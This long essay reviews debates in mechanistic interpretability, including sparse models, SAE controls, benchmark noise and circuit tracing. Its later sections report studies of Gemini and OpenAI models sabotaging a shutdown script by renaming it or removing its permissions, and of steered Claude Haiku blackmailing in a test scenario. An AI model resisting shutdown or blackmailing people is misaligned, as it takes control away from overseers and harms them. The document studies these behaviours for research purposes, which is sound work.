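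Gao admits that none of these tests is foolproof and that the field is a long way from passing the hard ones. The strongest measures anyone can devise, he writes, give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of progress to measure. But he sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who meets a stricter standard may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and few people want to publish that. To solve this, he proposes that the field value rigour more.

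Every method scores zero on the strongest tests of an explanation, which is a problem for a strict version of this view. If dependable use required passing those tests, nobody could yet depend on any feature in any model. The zeros also can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests to guide their work. Researchers who try to raise their scores on the weaker tests could repeat the DeepMind team's mistake with SAE error and improve a number without learning whether the improvement matters.

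### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence that the aim is feasible comes from his own team's work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, to be zero. An ordinary "dense" network uses almost every weight. The researchers started with dense models and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so training tends to keep concepts separate.

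The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched automatically for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it, with every other node frozen at its average over the training data. A node is a neuron or a channel, and a channel is a single entry in the lists of numbers that the network's parts read and write. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell severely.

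One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

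A more revealing circuit predicts the closing brackets of Python lists. A simple list ends with one closing bracket, and a nested list, whose last item is itself a list, ends with two. The model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far, whereas a person would count them. A later attention head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In ten words of code, a simple list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. In a nested list 40 words long, the average is only 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket.

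Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does fail on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too.

This is the best evidence for Gao's claim that knowing a mechanism can help researchers predict a failure. The researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake the model should make, then confirmed that it made it. Someone who knew only the feature would probably have described it as "active in proportion to how deeply the list is nested", which looks right on short lists and gives no reason to expect a failure on long ones. Ordinary testing could also have exposed the failure, but only if someone had thought to try long lists.

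Gao measures progress against a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for indirect-object identification, in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the blocks that contain the network's neurons. The sparse models need roughly half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours that Gao considers about as complex.

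The newer circuits also pass a slightly stricter test. Gao's team froze the rest of the network at its average over all of the training text. Using the average over prompts for the same task would have helped the circuit by preserving whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

Gao concedes in a footnote that the comparison is difficult, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and his team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the tasks, which it chose because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

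To connect the work to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers. The edits show that it responds to the translated feature, but they don't establish that it contains the same circuit. The team hopes to build bridged models that cover one narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, in a frontier model.

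Knowing the circuit for one task also does not show what its parts do elsewhere. Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted one at a time, which was not true of the dense models in the study.

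### The problem of hidden structure

Another commenter on Gao's essay questions whether the ambitious goal is achievable under any reading. If the goal is for a person to understand everything in a network, the commenter argues, nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If the goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the network, given enough time, they would still need all the detail to be certain of one answer, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes it wrong. That leaves the goal of finding answers that are more robust than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks that self-repair and "negative heads" (attention heads that push against the right answer) make it hard in practice. The commenter also asks why work that aims only for robustness shouldn't be called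 pragmatic.

The sparse models suggest how quickly the problem grows. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a patient person could check the other 32. The list circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and other parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account add 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could get far in tracing that circuit without examples of the task. These are very simple behaviours in very small models, so the commenter seems right that nobody will rule out hidden structure throughout a large one.

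The two camps may still want different things. An answer that rests on a traced mechanism takes much more work than one that rests on a steering result, so someone has to decide whether the extra assurance is worth the effort. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious research, thinks much of it is more likely to apply to very different future models, and suspects that the two sides disagree little about what to do. Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff.

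A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole. In that case, someone could safely rely on a circuit only if they could tell which region a new prompt belonged to. The quotation-mark circuit is a mild example of this, since only some of its nodes have the same meaning on ordinary code as on the task.

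### Are ordinary networks already legible?

Sparse training and SAEs are both responses to the belief that an ordinary network's neurons are too tangled to read. Cammarata disputes that belief and gives his evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on Goodfire's site that he calls a working hypothesis.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the smaller networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should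 instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings developed through what he calls recursive generalisation. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knew only that the neuron responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

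In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (he counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4% of them. He warns that the figures depend on how he treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

He advises nearly the opposite of starting from a chosen concept. He argues, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, that "deception" is probably made up of smaller parts that matter for alignment and that researchers will miss unless they look for them. He expects each explained neuron to narrow down what its neighbours could be doing, so mapping a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He calls his most hopeful conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

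Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the kind of test Gao wants. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy, because even the description "boats" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the ablation damage that this procedure could have recovered. This is much better than zero, but the test covers one neuron at a time and only where it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

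*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the companion to their work on unlearning, provides supporting evidence from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two functions if one looks only at the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. Its automated description does not mention "John".

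How far Cammarata is right depends partly on what people mean by a single job. Nanda thinks the essay defines it too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI ...* (2026). A post that Mowshowitz reproduces lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who considered the work merely fine, though he might have been expected to welcome it.

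The number of neurons a researcher would have to put together also matters. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error when testing 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model has to keep falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest needs about twenty times as many neurons for each word as the smallest. If this holds for frontier models, each neuron may be easier to read than people thought, but explaining any one prediction may take many more of them.

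## The view that understanding counts only if it beats simpler methods

Nanda's team and Gao disagree about how much of a network researchers need to understand, but both assume that understanding some of it helps. A sceptic wants evidence for that assumption. Suppose a developer computes a direction from examples of refusals, subtracts it, and finds that the model refuses less often. The developer has fitted a few thousand numbers to data and used them to change an output, which is ordinary machine learning. Calling the direction a "refusal feature" may have added nothing, and there was no benefit to looking inside the model if a sentence in the prompt would have reduced refusals as much.

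DeepMind's team accepts part of this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it classifies work by whether it uses the model's internals and, separately, by whether it tries to explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness used internals mainly for control, so the team classes it as work on "model internals" and not as interpretability. Reading a model's chain of thought is an attempt to explain behaviour without using the internals. The team is glad to do both kinds of work, but a steering vector's success is poor evidence that understanding is useful if nobody needed to understand anything to make the vector.

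### Two scoreboards

One critic of the pragmatic approach says that interpretability work can succeed in two ways. Researchers can learn something true about how a model works, or they can improve a chosen metric, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well at one and badly at the other.

The critic worries that researchers will come to judge work mainly by the metric, because a better number is easier to recognise than an insight. Interpretability researchers would then have to do the extra work of studying internals while competing against black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. Projects would survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned from them. The critic's example is a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that it may describe things the activation does not contain, and that they can't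 tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. The critic thinks the tool could fail both to beat simpler methods and to provide understanding, and wants researchers to commit to one standard or the other.

The DeepMind team thinks a new method must be compared with baselines, but an explanation only has to pass a falsifiable test, without beating another method. This distinction answers the charge that the approach is confused, but leaves the worry that explanations may not stay useful as models change. The team itself expects most contributions to safety to be methods, because facts about today's models seldom apply directly to future ones. It values the work on familiar and unfamiliar names more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things than for what it showed about hallucination.

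### The case against mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the project of tracing mechanisms rests on a mistake. They treat a large model as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, in which many weak connections together produce the behaviour. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

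They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out a model's unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, they suggest, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place.

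Their remaining evidence is the field's track record. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used another dataset. DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent".

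In a vision published seven months later, the DeepMind team concedes that near-complete reverse engineering is a long way off but disputes that the research has produced little, citing results such as the finding that models plan ahead. Gao's sparse models are a partial answer to the argument from compression, because the short account of how one of them closes Python lists predicted an unusual case, its failure on long nested lists. But that was a simple task in a very small model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are talking about frontier systems.

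They instead recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. This method uses a feature before anyone knows its circuit, so if their case against tracing mechanisms is right, it strengthens the argument for partial understanding. Representation engineering would still have to beat a prompt, as any other method would.

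### How to test whether understanding helped

To find out whether knowledge of a feature is useful, an experimenter has to hold the task fixed and vary only what the researcher knows. Imagine a coding model that falsely claims to have run its tests in 40% of trials. Several groups try to lower that figure without making the code worse. Every group gets the same time and the same number of attempts, and the experimenter scores the results on new prompts. Here are some invented results:

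| What the group uses | False claims afterwards |
|---|---|
| A random direction of matching strength | 38% |
| SAE features, with measured effects but no descriptions | 25% |
| The same features and measurements, with descriptions | 24% |
| A direction from a probe trained on labelled examples | 22% |
| A sentence added to the prompt | 18% |

The SAE features clearly have an effect, since they beat the random direction by 13 points. Knowing what they are supposed to mean adds only one point, which could easily be noise. The prompt beats all the other methods tested. Reporting only the fall from 40% to 24% would make the experiment look like a success for interpretability. To measure the benefit of tracing the circuit, the experimenter could add a group that also received the features' upstream and downstream links.

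If a group tries 1,000 features and keeps the best, it should be compared with the best of 1,000 random directions, because some directions will do well by luck. It would also help to give one group descriptions of other features. If that group does as well as the group with the right descriptions, the content of the descriptions can't be what helped.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct random control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Besides the test on artificial activations described earlier, they compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions that had random parts.

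An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the directions that rebuild the activation. In one version, the researchers fixed the decoder's directions at random. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

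The table gives results for one SAE design, with 73,728 features per SAE, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The probing test uses a single feature to predict a property of a text, such as its language, and guessing scores 0.50. In the editing test, the researchers alter features so that the model's answers place Paris in Japan, for example, but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and at leaving the others alone.

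| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model using the feature descriptions to predict whether a feature would be active on a passage was also right nearly as often for the soft-frozen version (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%). A readable description and a good probing score are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

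The soft-frozen version is a weaker control than it sounds. Under its rule, a direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.6 to (0, 1), a direction at right angles to the start. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have essentially no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but the rule still lets them move much closer to one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a direction at right angles to the start.

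Holding the decoder completely fixed is a cleaner test of its directions, and the editing score then dropped to 0.55. An edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the target fact but leave every other fact alone. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, and the editing results suggest that trained directions have some value.

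### How reliable the benchmarks are

A small gap between the scores of a trained SAE and a random one could also mean that the test is too noisy to detect a larger gap. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which Korznikov and colleagues also used. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. For probing with one feature, two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the random-decoder version in the table above is 0.03. The comparison is rough, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs of different SAEs, but a test this noisy could easily miss a real advantage. A newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 has a threshold of 0.004.

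Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, have a worse problem. In the first, the experimenter deliberately trains a biased probe, for instance on data in which every doctor is a man, then ablates the features tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second checks whether ablating the features for one class, such as a profession, damages that class's probe more than the others. When Chanin ablated 500 features in each test, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained. Taken at face value, this would mean training makes an SAE worse. He advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

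The suite often fails to distinguish SAEs that differ in one small setting, which is the comparison developers mostly make. Chanin trained four such variants with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants reliably, and four of those measure only how well the SAE rebuilds the activation or preserves the model's output. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The metrics' rankings correlated moderately for SAEs of very different designs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and hardly at all for similar ones (0.08).

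A published improvement on one of these benchmarks may be luck, which supports the sceptic, but a failure to beat a random baseline may also be luck, which weakens the sceptic's case.

### Whether readable features steer better

If understanding a feature helps people use it, SAEs with clearer features should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict when the feature would be active. They scored steering with the method from AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods have beaten SAEs. A judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score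 is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

Interpretability and steering performance were only weakly related. Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair, was 0.298, meaning that the SAE with the more interpretable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (tau = 0.54). It was slightly negative among SAEs with around 500 features active at once, though that result could be due to chance.

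Wang and colleagues then chose features without using their descriptions. They strengthened each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words rose or fell. Choosing the features that caused the largest changes improved steering scores by about 52% on average over the best existing selection method. Among these features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

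This is good evidence for the sceptic, since measuring a feature's effect improved steering more than being able to describe the feature did. But the scores are averages over whole SAEs, so they can't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE. The interpretability score also measures only how well someone knows when a feature is active, so it would miss any knowledge of what the feature does to later layers.

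### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The sceptic's best example is an investigation by interpretability researchers who never looked inside the model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could be a sign of a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Nanda's team investigated whether it was.

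In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems by running a command that fetched the next one. On the third call, a message warned that the next call would shut the machine down, which would stop the model from submitting its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it made that call, so even a brief look around the file system instead was non-compliance. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the opening instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the other 16% of runs, it did things like read the shutdown script, rename it or remove the permission to run it.

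The team then read what Gemini wrote just after the shutdown message. Whenever it did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths, or at least save its progress. The user had given it two conflicting orders without saying which mattered more. The team therefore rewrote the instruction to specify that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, and compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 runs.

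Two further experiments tested the explanation. In the first, the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should provoke any survival drive, and Gemini still complied every time. In the second, the team restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown request to after the maths, so that nothing conflicted, and Gemini again complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs each.

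The evidence has limits, most of which the team points out. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The last rise in compliance may not be due to precedence alone, because the rewritten instruction also told the model to keep calling the command. The team added this because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether as its way of accepting shutdown. Gemini also often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. In 89% of the non-compliant runs where it had been warned, it considered whether the message was part of the real puzzle.

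Other wordings worked less well. Palisade's own clarified prompts, one of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it, according to *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. DeepMind's researchers also found these prompts less effective in their own setup. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a larger study of thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user. Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording. The DeepMind team guesses that such models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it can't check this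 without access to their internals.

A commenter on the write-up suggested that the model's reasoning may treat avoiding shutdown as useful for many goals, but give this less weight than an explicit order. Clear instructions would then hide the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that a drive to finish this particular task explains everything they saw. A general drive to avoid shutdown might also exist, but this experiment is no longer evidence for it.

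The team did come to understand something about Gemini, and it confirmed its explanation by predicting the effect of a change in wording. The case is evidence against using more demanding methods before trying simpler ones. The result also depended on Gemini writing down its reasons, which newer models do less reliably. Both explanations in the dispute with the commenter predict that the model will comply when instructions are clear, so more runs with the same prompts won't settle it. Testing new situations might, or examining what the model represents when it decides.

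### What each kind of evidence supports

Comparing a method with a simpler baseline shows whether the method is worth using, but not what a feature is or does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers may conclude about a feature's identity and function from each kind of evidence. It draws on neuroscience, which has faced the same problem for decades.

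A probe can find information in a model without showing that the model uses it, and Hu and colleagues cite research in which probing accuracy did not track how much the information mattered to behaviour. Ablation or steering can show that the information matters, but the same result may fit several explanations of what the feature does.

Hu and colleagues use birdsong to illustrate the problem. When researchers suddenly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down. When they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, which would adapt given time, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. A steering vector is a sudden disturbance of the same kind. Even if it beats a prompt, a probe and a random direction, we learn only that changing the direction affects the model's behavior,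 and we still don't know what role the direction normally plays.

To establish a feature's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and predict what should change when they disturb it, where the change should occur, and what should stay the same. To learn how several parts work together, they need a series of interventions whose results would differ depending on how the parts are arranged. In mice, one half of a motor area recovered its activity after researchers briefly silenced it, but when they silenced both halves, the activity did not return before the mouse had to move. Each half could evidently restore the other, which no experiment on one half alone would have revealed.

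Hu and colleagues add that researchers should treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis too. A network might carry out a computation with single neurons, features, or larger patterns, and finding one of these does not show that it is the right level to study. They cite evidence that SAEs trained separately on the same model find different features, although the larger subspaces those features occupy stay much the same. If so, a finding about a single feature may not hold after the SAE is retrained, and researchers should check whether it does before building on it.

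## Does a feature's description predict what the feature does?

A reader might use the description "French text" to predict when a feature will be active, how changing it will affect the model's French, and what else the change will affect. The usual way to check a description is to test it on new text, which tests only the prediction about activity. A researcher who steers with the feature also needs to predict how the change will affect the model's French, and a developer who leaves the edit running in a product needs to know the side effects too.

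### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model what colour grass is and examined the transcoder features active on the question. Two of them, A and B, looked almost identical. Their top examples were passages of computer code about the colour green, and the output words they promoted most were all related to "green". Both were active on the same word of the question and sat in similar middle layers. The model answered "Red" when the researchers inhibited B, but still answered "Green" when they inhibited A.

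The two features differ in which later features they affect. Feature A links to features for hex colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. Feature B links to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model write the word "green". If A is about green in hex codes, inhibiting it should change the model's answer when someone asks for a code. To test this, the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

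The description "green" was misleading about what A does, although it correctly described when A is active. The hex question is the most persuasive part of the experiment because the researchers used the links to choose a new prompt that could have shown their interpretation was wrong.

### Ranking the downstream links

A feature can have links to a great many later features, so a researcher needs a way to pick out the important ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* on one prompt as

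*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the "virtual weight", or how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. In the simplest case, described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the virtual weight is the overlap between the direction the source writes along and the direction the target reads (0.6 in the earlier transcoder example). Ameisen and colleagues add up the weights along every route from source to target, because their features can write to many layers and attention can carry the features' output to other words.

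Ameisen and colleagues found that raw virtual weights are often hard to interpret because of interference. Two features may have a large weight between them only because their directions overlap, even if they are never active on the same text. Goel and colleagues therefore ranked links across prompts with an adjusted measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), which favours links between features that tend to be active together.

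A simplified version multiplies each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation on text where the target feature is active. For example, a feature might have a weight of 0.9 to a tennis feature and 0.4 to a feature for hex digits. If its average activation is 0.1 on text about tennis and 3 on text containing hex codes, the links score 0.09 and 1.2, so the hex link now ranks above the tennis link.

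*Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that this adjustment can produce TWERA values that differ greatly from the transcoder's own weights, so the ranking depends on the text used to compute the averages. A link that matters only in rare, dangerous situations could rank low because the text contained few of them. The calculation also holds attention fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has by changing which words the model attends to.

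### Ten groups of look-alikes

To test whether links help with other features, Goel and colleagues put together 10 groups of 3 to 5 features with similar-looking records. In each group, inhibiting only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect, and varied the information they gave it about the features.

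Each ranking's score is (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), where rank is the position of the right feature. If Opus puts the right feature second out of four, the score is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. First place scores 0 and last place scores 1. Random guessing would put the right feature in each of the four places equally often, for an average score of (0 + 0.33 + 0.67 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for groups of three and five.

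| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted output words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream links | 0.381 |
| Examples, output words and downstream links | 0.355 |

With the standard record (examples and output words), Opus did only slightly better than guessing. The links helped more than the output words did, but only modestly. Adding them improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355, which moved the right feature up about a quarter of a place in a group of four, from an average position of 2.34 to 2.07.

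Ten groups is also a very small sample, even though Opus ranked each one 6 to 10 times with the candidates in different orders. If the right feature in a single group had moved from last place to first, the average would have fallen by about 0.1, as much as it fell with the links. Anthropic's team calls these posts preliminary and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, so the near-chance score for standard records does not show how well descriptions predict effects for features in general.

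In one group, the prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, and all three candidate features promoted words related to blue. The first was a general colour feature. The second feature's examples seemed to be about blue, but its links led to features for RGB values, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. When the researchers looked at the examples again, they saw that they concerned those three colours as a set. The examples had contained some of the evidence, but it was easy to miss without the links. The third feature was about naming the colour blue. Inhibiting it changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting either of the others left the answer unchanged.

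### The desperation features

Goel and colleagues applied the same method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know whether strengthening any of them would change this behaviour.

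The candidate features had similar top examples and promoted similar words. Most had links to features for discussing desperation, while one had links that suggested being desperate and acting on it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature, but strengthening the others had no effect.

An auditor who chose a feature by its description could easily have picked one of the others, seen no effect, and concluded that desperation had nothing to do with blackmail. The links pointed to a better candidate. But this is one feature in one scenario. The result shows that adding the feature can cause blackmail, not that the feature is responsible when an unsteered model blackmails someone. Strengthening it might also have made the model less likely to notice it was in a test.

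### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature can be active on a word without making the model write that word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in one of Google's Gemma models that is strongly active on "primary". Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" over and over. The feature detects "primary", and later layers use that information to predict the next word, so the model behaved as if the previous word had been "primary".

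Arad and colleagues call this an input feature. An output feature directly raises the probability of particular words. One such feature, in a later layer, promotes "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although it promotes none of the words on which it was most active.

Separate scores measure the two roles. Both use the 20 output words that the feature directly promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating words that are among those 20. If 41 of 50 are, the score is 0.82, which is close to the "primary" feature's score.

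For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and greatly strengthen the feature. They find the word on the list that the model now ranks highest and calculate

(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

where *r* is the word's rank among all possible next words, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the word's probability. They then subtract the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words. If steering makes "hair" the top word with a probability of 0.8, the output score is almost exactly 0.8. If the best word on the list only reaches rank 20,000 with a probability of 0.000005, the score is 0.000004.

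Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models and found few that scored highly on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both. The few that scored highly on both often promoted words that usually appear with a given word instead of the word itself. For example, strengthening a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

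Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of listed words in the steered text, from about 0.5–0.6 per passage to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Removing low-scoring features also helped among late-layer features alone, so the score does more than identify late layers. But this test is partly circular, because the output score and the word count both depend on whether steering promotes the same 20 listed words.

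AxBench, the steering benchmark described earlier, is a more independent test. Filtering raised the score there from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. AxBench reports a score of about 1.07 for a plain prompt at both layers.

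### Why activity is a poor guide to effects

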